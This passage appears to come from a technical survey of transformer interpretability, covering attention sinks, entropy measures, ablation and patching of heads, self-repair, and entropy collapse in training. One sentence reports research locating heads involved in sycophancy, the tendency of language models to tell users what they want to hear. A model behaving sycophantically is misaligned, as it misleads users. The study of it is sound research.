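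Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 of Clark and colleagues' segments. Within a head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths was on average 22% of their mean. That is a moderate spread, so for most tokens the weight gives a reasonable first impression of the size of the contribution. For certain tokens, though, the length systematically offsets the weight:

| Token | Rank correlation between weight and vector length |
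|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Start marker | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

Separators that receive more attention tend to have shorter vectors. As a result, separators, start markers and punctuation generally contributed little, even though they received a large share of the attention weight.

Vector length also depends on how common a word is. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent and found a correlation of 0.75 between a word's rank and the length of its vector, so rarer words tended to have longer vectors. The correlation between rank and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT therefore seems to reduce the influence of common words mainly by giving them shorter value vectors, an effect that is almost invisible in the attention weights alone.

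Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer and linked each English word to the German word with the largest contribution. The links matched manual word alignments better when they measured contributions by vector length than when they used the attention weights alone. This suggests that the lengths are informative about how the model translates, and not only about separators.

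Lengths still ignore direction. The contributions (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0) both have length 1.5, but they add up to zero. The matched brackets cancel in this way. A long contribution may also have no effect on the answer if later layers don't use its direction.

### BERT's separators as attention sinks

An attention sink is a position that attracts a disproportionate share of attention. BERT's separators are an early example, receiving over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10. Most of Clark and colleagues' segments had 128 tokens, two of them separators, so uniform attention would have given the separators only about 1.6%.

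Clark and colleagues thought it more likely that heads attend to a separator as a "no-op", a computing term for an instruction that does nothing, than that separators collect information about the whole segment for other tokens to read. Separators that collected this information should attend broadly, but they put more than 90% of their attention on themselves and each other.

Their main evidence was that the gradients with respect to these weights were very small. The formula for a head's output helps to explain why. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, then

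$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = g \cdot f(x_j)$$

A short vector $f(x_j)$ therefore makes the gradient small, so the small gradients and the short vectors are not independent evidence for the no-op account. Measuring the lengths still adds information, because a gradient can also be small when a long vector points in a direction that doesn't affect the loss.

A small gradient also doesn't mean that the model could do without the separator. The gradient measures the effect of changing one weight while the others stay the same. In the actual network the weights must sum to one, so any weight taken from the separator goes to other tokens, whose vectors are longer. Guan and colleagues' experiment with even attention showed how much damage this can do.

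### Why a head might need a sink

The no-op account starts from the fact that softmax weights must sum to one. Even when no position is relevant, a head must put its weight somewhere, and putting it on a position whose value vector is near zero adds almost nothing to the head's output.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show what this does to a head's output. If the sink has a weight of $s$ and a value vector close to zero, then

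$$\text{output} \approx (1-s) \sum_{j \ne \text{sink}} \frac{\alpha_j}{1-s}\, v_j$$

The sum on the right is the ordinary weighted average over the other tokens, with their weights rescaled to sum to one. The sink weight therefore determines how much this average is scaled down. With a sink weight of 0.9, the head outputs a tenth of the average, and with a weight of 0.2 it outputs four fifths.

In several language models with ordinary softmax attention, Fu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector was close to zero compared with those of later tokens. Setting it to exactly zero barely reduced performance. This is stronger evidence than a small gradient because it tests the effect of removing the value vector entirely.

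But could a head also produce no output by attending to a sink with a large value vector and cancelling it with the other tokens? Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that this is impossible when attention is concentrated enough. Suppose that a head puts at least $1-\epsilon$ of its weight on the sink, that its output has a length of at most $\delta$, and that no value vector is longer than $V$. The other tokens together can then contribute at most $\epsilon V$. The sink's own contribution can't be longer than $\delta + \epsilon V$, or the other tokens couldn't cancel enough of it. Dividing by the sink's weight gives

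$$\lVert v_{\text{sink}}\rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}$$

If $V$ is 1, $\delta$ is 0.02 and the sink receives 90% of the weight, the sink's value vector can have a length of at most 0.13. If the sink receives only half of the weight, the bound is 1.04, which is uninformative because no value vector is longer than 1. The lemma is therefore useful only for individual rows that are strongly concentrated, and an average of 50% over a layer, as in BERT, is not enough.

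Fesser and colleagues also trained a single attention head on a task that sometimes requires an output of zero. The inputs were random vectors. If an input had a positive dot product with a fixed vector, the correct output was zero, and otherwise it was the input itself, so a head that always output zero would fail. In every run they tested, when the correct output was zero, the trained head attended to a token whose value vector had shrunk almost to zero, rather than spreading its weight over several tokens whose value vectors cancelled out.

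If sinks arise because heads must produce outputs at positions where they have nothing to add, a model trained to make fewer predictions should need less of a sink. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, tested this with models of about one million parameters that had to retrieve a value from a sequence of symbols. On average, 31.6% of a model's attention went to the first token when it was also trained to predict the next symbol at every position, compared with 4.9% when it was trained only on the final answer.

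The two versions retrieved the right value about equally often, 32.0% and 33.3% of the time. Picking a value from the sequence at random would succeed 25% of the time, so neither had learned the task well. The shares in the three runs with predictions everywhere varied a lot (45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%), but all three were above the shares in the other version, which were close to 5%. This supports the prediction, although a model trained at every position also learns different things, which could contribute to the sink.

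### Sinks that carry information

Concentrated attention can also carry information that a task requires. In another task, Fesser and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to add a transformed copy of one selected token to every position. One layer learned to attend mainly to the selected token from every position. The attention map had the same vertical stripe as a no-op sink, but the selected token's value vector was as long as those of other tokens. Fesser and colleagues call this a broadcast.

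They tell these cases apart by measuring the length of the sink's value vector and the variety of the head's outputs. If every position receives the same vector at a different scale, the matrix of outputs has rank approximately one.

The vision transformer DINOv2 had two kinds of attention sink. In the early to middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual. In the deeper layers, other sinks had value vectors of normal length and spread nearly the same vector to all positions.

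They tested this interpretation by changing the value vectors. Setting the short vectors to zero hardly affected the model's final representations, while replacing them with an ordinary token's vector had a much larger effect. Setting the long vectors to zero had a large effect, but replacing one with the sink's vector from a different image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary token's vector. The sinks with long vectors therefore seem to add mostly the same vector whatever the image shows, so "broadcast" in these heads doesn't necessarily mean that the sink summarises the image.

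### Other accounts of sinks

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reviews several other explanations. One is that large parameters in early MLP layers produce a few extremely large values in the hidden states of certain tokens. In this account, the outliers make those tokens' keys match almost any query, so softmax gives the tokens most of the weight.

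The strongest evidence comes from an experiment on a mixture-of-experts model, whose MLP layers consist of many separate networks called experts. Removing the three experts (of 6,144) that produced the outliers made the sinks collapse, and the model's text became repetitive and uninformative. The sinks therefore depend on these experts, but losing the sinks may not be what damaged the text, since the experts may have other functions.

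Another account is that the sink acts as a fixed bias. In several models, the vector that sinks contribute is nearly the same at every position and for every input. When researchers gave GPT-2 an extra learned key and value that belonged to no token, the model no longer developed sinks. This account is broader than the no-op account because a constant vector isn't necessarily zero. It also fits the sinks in DINOv2 whose vectors could be swapped with those of sinks from other images but couldn't be removed.

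Some researchers instead see sinks as fixed reference points that help organise the other tokens' representations. Su and colleagues note that the evidence for this is mostly correlational.

The sum-to-one constraint may explain why a sink is useful, and the outliers may explain how the network directs weight to it. Su and colleagues treat these accounts as complementary, and say that researchers still know little about how sinks form during training.

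Part of the disagreement comes from how a sink is defined. Su and colleagues require a sink to be uninformative as well as highly attended, while Fesser and colleagues define it by attention alone. The selected token in the broadcast task isn't a sink under the first definition. Someone who has only an attention map can apply only the second.

### Attention designs that don't need a sink token

If sinks arise because attention weights must sum to one, they should disappear when that constraint is relaxed. GPT-OSS, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI, adds a learned term to the denominator of softmax. The term takes a share of the weight but has no value vector, so the weights on actual tokens can sum to less than one. Su and colleagues report that a similar change, adding 1 to the denominator, reduced attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%.

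Another method keeps softmax unchanged and multiplies the head's output by a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. A gate near zero directly suppresses the head's output. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens with this kind of gate had no attention sink. According to Rizwan and colleagues' summary of that work, separate gates for each head reduced attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% in a model with 15 billion parameters. When all heads used the same gate, the figure was still 30.1%. This fits the no-op account, because a shared gate can't suppress one head without suppressing the others.

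Rizwan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect in their small models. Adding gates lowered the first token's share of attention from 31.6% to 26.1%, a drop much smaller than the variation between runs. The average gate value was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the large model, so the small models had not learned to close their gates. Adding gates is therefore not enough to remove sinks if the model doesn't learn to close the gates during training.

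Gates can also change which kind of sink appears. When Fesser and colleagues trained a vision transformer with gates, the number of no-op sinks per image fell from 0.25 to zero, but the number of broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Classification accuracy rose slightly, from 60.2% to 61.0%. A gate gives a head another way to do nothing, but it doesn't replace a broadcast sink, which distributes a shared vector.

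Some recent models have attention maps in only a minority of their layers. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers use linear attention, which updates a fixed-size memory, as an LSTM does, instead of computing softmax weights over all earlier tokens. Entropy and JSD in their usual form can describe only the other 24 layers.

### What a sink does to entropy

As the earlier separator example showed, leaving out one token can turn a row that looks focused into an even one. If that token is a sink with a value vector of zero, the even row better describes what the head contributes. For example, the weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), where 0.9 is the sink's weight, have an entropy of 0.394 nats, or 36% of the maximum for three positions. Without the sink, the rescaled weights are (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.693 nats, the maximum for two positions.

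For a sink with weight $s$, the entropy of any row splits into two parts:

$$H = \underbrace{-s\ln s - (1-s)\ln(1-s)}_{\text{sink or not}} \;+\; (1-s)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the other weights after rescaling. In the example, the first part is 0.325 and the second is 0.069. Over 80% of the entropy therefore comes from how the head divides its weight between the sink and everything else.

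As the sink's weight grows, entropy reveals less and less about the remaining tokens:

| Weight on the sink | Entropy if the rest is on one token | Entropy if the rest is even over 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

A head that puts half its weight on a sink and half on one other token has an entropy of 0.69. A head that puts 0.9 of its weight on the sink and spreads the rest equally over 100 other tokens has an entropy of 0.79. These entropies are close, although the heads' outputs have nearly opposite patterns. Differences in average entropy between heads may therefore mostly reflect how often each head is inactive.

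The number of sinks also affects entropy. If the head with the weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) split its 0.9 evenly among four empty positions instead of putting it all on one, its entropy would rise from 0.394 to 1.642 with no change in its output. Something similar may happen when a model processes the pieces of a long text separately and then attends to all of them, because each piece has its own first token. *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor* (2024) finds that performance in this setting correlates strongly with attention entropy. Placing the same short instruction before every piece gave the model a shared sink and lowered the entropy. But the extra tokens also changed the hidden states, so the lower entropy may not be the cause of any benefit.

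Researchers can avoid much of this confusion by reporting the sink's weight $s$ separately from the entropy of the remaining weights. Vig and Belinkov's exclusion rule for GPT-2 is one version of this approach. It also makes sense to weight each row by $1-s$ when averaging over rows. Otherwise, a row that passes on 1% of its average counts as much as one that passes on all of it.

This correction is appropriate only if the sink is empty. Deleting a broadcast sink would discard the head's main contribution, so researchers should first check the length of the sink's value vector. Alternatively, they can calculate entropy from the lengths of the contributions, which doesn't require deciding which tokens are sinks. For the earlier example with contributions of 0.09, 0.2 and 0.2, the shares are 0.18, 0.41 and 0.41, and the entropy is 1.04, or 95% of the maximum for three positions. This measure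 also ignores the directions of the vectors.

Comparing different attention designs requires the same care. The three heads below give identical outputs if the sink token's value vector is zero:

| Design | Weights on the two words | What reduces the output | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.9 on a sink token | 0.394 |
| Extra term in the denominator | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.9 on no token | 0.394 with the extra term, 0.693 without it |
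| Gated output | 0.5 and 0.5 | A gate of 0.1 | 0.693 |

The gated head and the ordinary one both take the same average of the same two words and output a tenth of it. Comparing only their published entropies could still suggest that the gated head attends more broadly.

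## Removing and patching transformer heads

Researchers remove or patch a head and run the model again to find out whether later layers use what that head adds to the residual stream. If entropy, sink share or similarity to other heads indicates how much a head matters, it should predict how much the output changes.

### How ablation and patching work

Ablation tests whether a trained model needs a head:

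1. Run the model on a set of inputs and record its loss or accuracy.
2. Run it on the same inputs again, but replace the head's output at every position with something uninformative.
3. Let the later layers recalculate, then compare the result with step 1.

The test's result depends on what replaces the head's output. Zero ablation inserts a vector of zeros, removing everything the head adds. Mean ablation inserts the head's average output over many inputs, removing only the part that varies between inputs. Suppose a head adds 7 to a score for positive reviews and 5 for negative ones. Zero ablation changes the scores by 7 and 5, while mean ablation replaces both contributions with their average, 6, and changes each score by 1. The difference matters for heads whose attention sinks add nearly the same vector to every input, because zero ablation removes that vector and mean ablation keeps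 it.

A third option is resample ablation, which replaces the head's output with its output on an unrelated text. Rushing and Nanda (2024) mainly use this version in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*.

Some variants change only attention weights. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) spreads a head's weight evenly over all visible tokens, so the value vectors still enter the average. It also calls this mean ablation, so readers need to check what a paper means by the term. Removing a head also changes the attention maps of later layers. To prevent this, *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) uses a "pattern-preserving" ablation, which records all the attention weights in a normal run and reuses them while the head is missing. Later layers can then respond only through their value vectors. The results were similar to those of ordinary zero ablation.

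Activation patching usually works in the opposite direction, by putting information back:

1. Choose a clean input and a corrupted version that produces a different output.
2. Run the model on the clean input and store the head's output.
3. Run the model on the corrupted input, with the stored output in place of the head's own.
4. Calculate how much of the difference this restores:

$$\text{restoration} = \frac{\hat y_{\text{patched}} - \hat y_{\text{corrupted}}}{\hat y_{\text{clean}} - \hat y_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

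A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the clean output completely. Ablation and patching can give different results. If two heads carry the same information and the model needs only one, removing either changes nothing, but patching either restores the output. If the model needs both, removing either damages the output, but patching only one may restore very little.

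### Pruning translation models in 2019

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zero-ablated the heads of an English-to-French transformer one at a time. Removing a head changed the BLEU score significantly for only 8 of the 96 encoder self-attention heads, and in four of those cases the score rose. With a significance threshold of 0.01, we would expect about one of the 96 tests to be significant by chance. Most layers still worked with a single head. The clearest exception was the last layer of attention from the decoder to the encoder, where keeping only the best head lowered the model's BLEU score of 36.05 by 13.56 points.

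These results don't mean that a model can lose most of its heads at once. Michel and colleagues next removed heads from the whole network, starting with those that had the lowest estimated importance:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \text{output}_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\, \text{output}_h(x)} \right|$$

A head's importance score estimates how much scaling the head's output slightly would change the loss. A translation model could lose about 20% of its heads without a noticeable drop in performance, and a fine-tuned BERT about 40%. Beyond that, performance fell sharply.

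The importance estimate doesn't use the shape of the attention map. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) compared importance with confidence, which uses it. A head's confidence is its largest attention weight in each row, averaged over rows and ignoring the end-of-sentence token. A head with high confidence usually has low entropy. They estimated importance by tracing the score of the model's top prediction back through the network to each head.

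Confidence agreed reasonably well with importance. The one clear exception was the most important head in the first layer, which had low confidence. This head attended most to the rarest words in the sentence, so its largest weight was informative about its function even though the weight was modest.

To prune the encoder, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate, added a penalty for open gates and continued training. An English-to-Russian model kept only 10 of its 48 encoder heads and lost 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, a model with 4 heads lost 0.25 BLEU. Heads that attended to a neighbouring word or followed a grammatical relation were pruned last. The neighbour heads were also among the most confident (their largest attention weight averaged above 0.8), so confident heads tended to remain. But a subtitle model with 17 heads still had a head that attended to rare words,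 which a ranking by confidence alone would have undervalued.

The encoder kept learning during pruning, so these results don't show that the other 38 heads did nothing in the original model. As heads were removed, some functions moved to the remaining ones, and heads that attended to neighbouring words began to follow grammatical relations too. This retraining may help explain why Voita and colleagues could remove so many more heads than Michel and colleagues, who didn't retrain.

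### Equal entropy, different effects in TabPFN

A cleaner test of entropy is to compare two heads with the same entropy. Gupta and colleagues did this in TabPFN-2.5, which has 18 layers with three heads each in the part that relates the columns of a table. The model had to infer the rule $y = ab + c$ from examples. Heads 0 and 2 in layer 0 both had a normalised entropy of 0.22. Removing layer 0's head 2 changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the peak effect of either other head, while removing its head 0 had almost no effect.

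Ablation separated the heads, whereas patching gave all three similar peak values. The table gives the largest effect of each head in standard deviations.

| Head | Ablation | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 (layer 13) | 0.228 (layer 13) |
| 1 | 0.016 (layer 12) | 0.196 (layer 12) |
| 2 | 0.076 (layer 0) | 0.228 (layer 6) |

Head 2 had its lowest entropy, 0.21, in layer 6, where patching it also had the largest effect. Gupta and colleagues see this agreement as converging evidence that the head does targeted work there. But removing head 2 had the largest effect in layer 0 on this task and in layer 16 on a second task, squaring the sum of 50 numbers. Its entropy was lowest in layer 6 on both tasks, so the entropy minimum did not identify the layer where the model depended most on this head.

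Gupta and colleagues conclude that selective attention is necessary but not sufficient for a head to matter. The layer 0 comparison shows that it isn't sufficient, but the claim that it is necessary has weaker support. On the second task, removing head 1 in layer 17 changed the predictions by 0.035 standard deviations, although its entropy never fell below 0.6 in the layers they measured.

Patching results also depend on how researchers corrupt the input. On the second task, Gupta and colleagues first replaced half of the 50 numbers with random values. The errors cancelled out, so the clean and corrupted predictions were almost the same on average. This left the denominator of the restoration formula close to zero, and large percentages appeared with some random seeds but not others. When they shifted ten of the numbers by 3 instead, the gap between clean and corrupted predictions was large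 enough to use. Patching head 0 in layer 5 restored 13.2% of this gap, but where patching heads 1 and 2 had the largest effects (25.5% and 18.5%), it moved the predictions further from the clean ones.

### Sink share as a sign of an idle head

Because empty sinks let a head add very little, heads with a large sink share should be relatively safe to remove. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, tested this in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Their sink score is the average weight that a head puts on the start marker, at position 0:

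$$S_h = \frac1T \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \alpha^{(h)}_{t,0}$$

They removed one head at a time and measured accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Removing a head with a high score left accuracy close to that of the full model. Removing low-scoring heads had more varied effects, with occasional drops in accuracy, especially in Gemma. A high score is thus a fairly good sign that removing a head will have little effect on accuracy, but a low score doesn't show that removing it will do harm. The early layers of Llama were a partial exception, because scores there were raised but removing heads still caused some losses of accuracy.

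Sok and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring heads together, without retraining, and left the first and last layers intact. The table gives accuracy in per cent. GSM8K consists of multi-step maths word problems.

| Model | Eight multiple-choice tests: full model | 12.5% pruned | 25% pruned | GSM8K: full model | 12.5% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8 | 64.1 | 62.4 | 39.2 | 26.3 |
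| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 66.9 | 63.1 | 49.1 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9 | 64.3 | 60.2 | 86.1 | 31.7 |

Pruning 12.5% of the heads barely changed the average on multiple-choice tests but cut Qwen's accuracy on word problems by more than half. Heads that look idle on one task can therefore matter on another. The drop may be partly due to how Sok and colleagues measured the sink scores. They used MMLU questions at the first step of generation, which reveals little about what the heads do during a long calculation. Even so, pruning by sink score preserved accuracy on GSM8K much better than two standard criteria, one based on parameter size and the other on both parameters and activations.

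The average length of a head's output, relative to other heads in its layer, is a better sign of an idle head than sink share. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 measures in 14 language models. For each input, the researchers zeroed the heads that a measure marked as inactive, then checked accuracy on MMLU. Relative output length ranked first in 8 models and in the top three in 13. On average, the models stayed within 1% of their original accuracy with more than 12% of their heads zeroed on a given input. Measuring only attention to the first token would have missed more than 7% of the inactive heads, partly because a head can also produce a short output by spreading its weight over several tokens with short value vectors.

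Sandoval-Segura and colleagues treated low entropy as a possible sign that a head is inactive. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) makes the opposite assumption, keeping the heads with the lowest entropy as the most informative and zeroing the rest. Either assumption can be right for a particular head, depending on whether the token it attends to most has a short or a long value vector. Using high entropy as the sign of inactivity instead wouldn't solve the problem. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues decided against it because heads that attend broadly are common in early layers, which tend to be important.

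### Correlations over many heads

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, report correlations for a whole model. In a 144-head language model halfway through training, they replaced one head's attention map at a time with a compact version of its average over inputs, while the value vectors still varied with the text. They then measured how much the loss rose for each of the 118 heads whose average map the compact version fitted well.

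| Property of the head | Rank correlation with the rise in loss |
|---|---|
| Variation of its attention map between inputs | 0.72 |
| Size of its output | 0.65 |
| Similarity of its output to the closest head in its layer | 0.01 |

Entropy had a correlation of −0.80 with variation, because broad heads tended to keep the same map from one input to the next. Given this and the 0.72 in the table, the correlation between entropy and the rise in loss must lie between −0.99 and −0.16, so replacing broad maps tended to raise the loss less. But after Li, Tai and colleagues adjusted for entropy and layer, variation still had a correlation of 0.54 with the rise in loss, so it contained information that entropy did not.

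This experiment measures how much fixing a head's attention weights harms the model, which can be much less than the harm from removing the head. Fixing the map of a head that always averages over the whole text does little harm, even if the model depends on that average. Li, Tai and colleagues found that removing the low-variation heads did more harm than fixing their maps when training continued for the same number of tokens. Heads selected with a gradient-based estimate like that of Michel and colleagues were also better to remove than the low-variation heads.

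The near-zero correlation for similarity suggests that a head with a close counterpart is not necessarily expendable. However, that correlation uses the similarity of the heads' outputs, while JSD compares their attention maps. Researchers could test redundancy directly by taking pairs of heads with a low JSD, removing one head from each pair and then both, and comparing the results with those for dissimilar pairs from the same layer.

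Attention measures can also miss relevant heads. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) looked for heads involved in sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Ablation revealed one head that the attention measures hadn't identified. Two other heads, which the researchers had expected to be selective for particular kinds of sycophancy, had almost no effect.

### How other components compensate

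If ablating a head has little effect, the head may have contributed little, or other parts of the model may have made up for its absence. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that after one attention layer was removed, another layer had a larger effect on the answer. This makes it hard to say which layer is responsible for the answer, since one produces it in the intact model and another can take over when that layer is removed.

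Rushing and Nanda measured this compensation, which they call self-repair, for single heads. They measured effects on the logit of the correct next token, which is the token's score before softmax. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to this logit without passing through later layers. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

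They found self-repair in many later heads across several families of models, using ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, so the prediction improved without the head. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, that effect was not clearly related to the result of removing them. A weak correlation between entropy and ablation effects could therefore arise partly because the model compensates for some heads more than others.

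Possibly 30% of the repair comes from a step that involves no other head. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the residual stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and the division enlarges everything that remains. For a head in the last layer that affects only the final residual stream, the change in the logit is

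$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose that the logit is 15, the head's direct effect of 0.5 disappears and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale thus hides more than half of the head's effect.

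Removing several heads at once can expose functions that they share. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that removing single heads had little effect for most samples. Its method therefore ablates 75% of the heads at a time, so that fewer remain to compensate. When more than half of the heads were ablated at a time, the method needed fewer heads to explain the model's behaviour equally well.

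### Changes caused by the intervention itself

Ablation can also put the model into a state it never reaches in normal use. Rushing and Nanda compared the three replacements for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The scaling factor fell for 91% of these tokens after resample ablation, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping. Agreement between several kinds of ablation is therefore better evidence than a result from zero ablation alone.

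Heavy pruning also changes the attention measures. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) removed 70% of a model's heads by setting their parameters to zero. Average entropy rose from 2.01 nats to 3.56 with heads chosen by parameter size and to 3.54 with heads chosen at random. Attention to the first token fell from 42% to 10% and 15%, respectively. Most of this change is an artefact, because a head with zeroed query and key matrices gives every token the same score. Its attention is therefore perfectly even, although it no longer adds anything to the residual stream. Entropy averages and head maps for a pruned model should exclude such heads.

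The effect of removing a head also depends on the text. Michel and colleagues repeated their single-head ablations on a second dataset for each model and found correlations above 0.5 between the two sets of effects. The most important heads tended to be the same on both datasets, but the rankings did not match completely. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on Llama-2-7B in which the loss from removing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub.

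## Attention measures tracked during training

Two heads with different entropies usually differ in other ways too, such as their layer and their value vectors. Following one model through training removes many of these differences. If researchers measure the same heads on the same data at many checkpoints, any change in the measure must come from training.

Researchers can also see whether the measure moved before, during or after a change in the model's behaviour. A shift in attention can't have caused a change in behaviour that came before it. Even if the shift came first, something else, such as growing parameters, could have caused both. To find out whether attention was the cause, researchers have to alter it and see whether the behaviour changes.

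### Entropy collapse and unstable training

Transformer training sometimes fails, with the loss oscillating or diverging (rising without recovering). In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) found that these failures coincided with very low attention entropy, which they call entropy collapse, in models for images, speech and translation. When they doubled the learning rate of a vision transformer, its attention entropy fell to nearly zero and training diverged.

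Because entropy and loss moved together, the timing doesn't show which affected the other. Zhai and colleagues therefore lowered entropy on purpose. They divided all attention scores by a temperature, normally 1, and cut it to 0.1 partway through training, which multiplied every score by ten. The result depended on when they did it:

- At epoch 10, while the learning rate was still warming up to its full value, entropy in the first layer dropped sharply and training became unstable.
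- At epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, although it ended up less accurate than a model they had left alone.

They also measured the sharpness of the loss, meaning its largest curvature. If the curvature is too high for the learning rate, updates overshoot and training diverges. Sharpness crossed the theoretical threshold after the early cut but not after the late one.

This experiment shows that a sudden increase in the scores can destabilise training, but it doesn't isolate entropy as the cause, because multiplying the scores by ten also makes them ten times as sensitive to changes in the queries and keys. To check whether any abrupt change would do the same damage, Zhai and colleagues raised the temperature to 100. Performance dropped but then recovered, so abruptness alone is an unlikely explanation. However, a higher temperature also makes the scores less sensitive,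 so the check can't separate the effect of sensitivity from that of entropy. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a causal relationship remains unclear.

### How large scores allow low entropy

Zhai and colleagues also proved how low entropy can go for scores of a given size. The spectral norm of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch a vector. Let $L$ be the spectral norm of $W_K W_Q^\top$, the product of the key and query matrices, multiplied by that of $XX^\top$, where $X$ contains the input vectors. A row of $n$ scores, treated as a vector, can't be longer than $L$. Its entropy then satisfies

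$$H \ge \ln\big(1+(n-1)\beta\big) + \frac{L\sqrt{n(n-1)}\,\beta}{1+(n-1)\beta}, \qquad \beta = \exp\!\left(-L\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{n-1}}\right)$$

The lowest entropy occurs when one score is high and all the others are equal and slightly negative. In that row, $\beta$ is the weight of each other position divided by the weight of the top one. For 128 positions, the formula gives:

| Limit on the length of the score row, $L$ | Lowest possible entropy, in nats |
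|---|---|
| 0 | 4.85 |
| 2 | 4.79 |
| 5 | 2.90 |
| 10 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 0.0006 |

The bound falls so steeply that a model whose scores keep growing can quickly lose almost all guarantee of broad attention. But entropy can still be high when scores are large. If all 128 scores in a row are 1, the row has a length of 11.3, yet its entropy is at the maximum because the scores are identical.

### The sigmaReparam remedy

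The remedy that Zhai and colleagues propose, sigmaReparam, controls the spectral norms of the network's parameter matrices. It replaces each matrix $W$ by

$$\widehat W = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma(W)}\,W$$

where $\sigma(W)$ is the spectral norm and $\gamma$ is a learned number that starts at 1. Dividing by $\sigma(W)$ sets the norm to 1, and multiplying by $\gamma$ lets training change it again. The model can therefore represent the same functions as before, but the norm of each matrix now depends on a single parameter. With common optimisers, the norm of a large matrix can otherwise grow rapidly, because the updates to its many entries add up.

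Zhai and colleagues tested eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up on a vision transformer. The ordinary model diverged in seven of them, while the model with sigmaReparam converged in all eight, even without its usual layer normalisation, and averaged 81.4% accuracy. A version without the learned $\gamma$ also trained stably but reached only 69.8% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for sigmaReparam's best recipe. This may be because scores that can't grow enough limit what the model learns.

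The translation results were more mixed. The table shows how many of three runs diverged or failed to train, for models with equally deep encoders and decoders. DeepNorm is an existing method that stabilises deep transformers by rescaling their residual connections and initial parameters.

| Layers in each half | Ordinary | Ordinary with sigmaReparam | DeepNorm | DeepNorm with sigmaReparam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
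| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

In the deepest models, greater stability came with lower test scores. With 50 layers, adding sigmaReparam to DeepNorm lowered the score from 29.2 to 28.3 BLEU. With 100 layers, DeepNorm alone failed in two runs and reached 29.2 BLEU in its one successful run. Adding sigmaReparam prevented the two failures, but the average score was 28.0.

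Entropy collapse was not the only cause of failure. The ordinary models with 50 and 100 layers also had vanishing gradients, and very large gradients in the early layers made some vision transformers unstable. Since sigmaReparam changes every linear layer, including those outside attention, its success doesn't prove that keeping entropy high stabilised training.

Even in the stable vision runs, entropy declined steadily throughout training, so a falling average is normal. The warning sign is a sudden drop to nearly zero while the loss or gradients become erratic.

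### Softmax and the variance of the scores

Softmax ignores any constant added to all the scores, so the differences between scores matter more than their size. Hong and Lee (2025), in *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse in Transformers*, accordingly trace the collapse to the variance of the scores within a row. If $n$ scores are independent and normally distributed with a small variance $v$, the expected entropy is approximately

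$$H \approx \ln n - \frac{n-1}{2n}\,v$$

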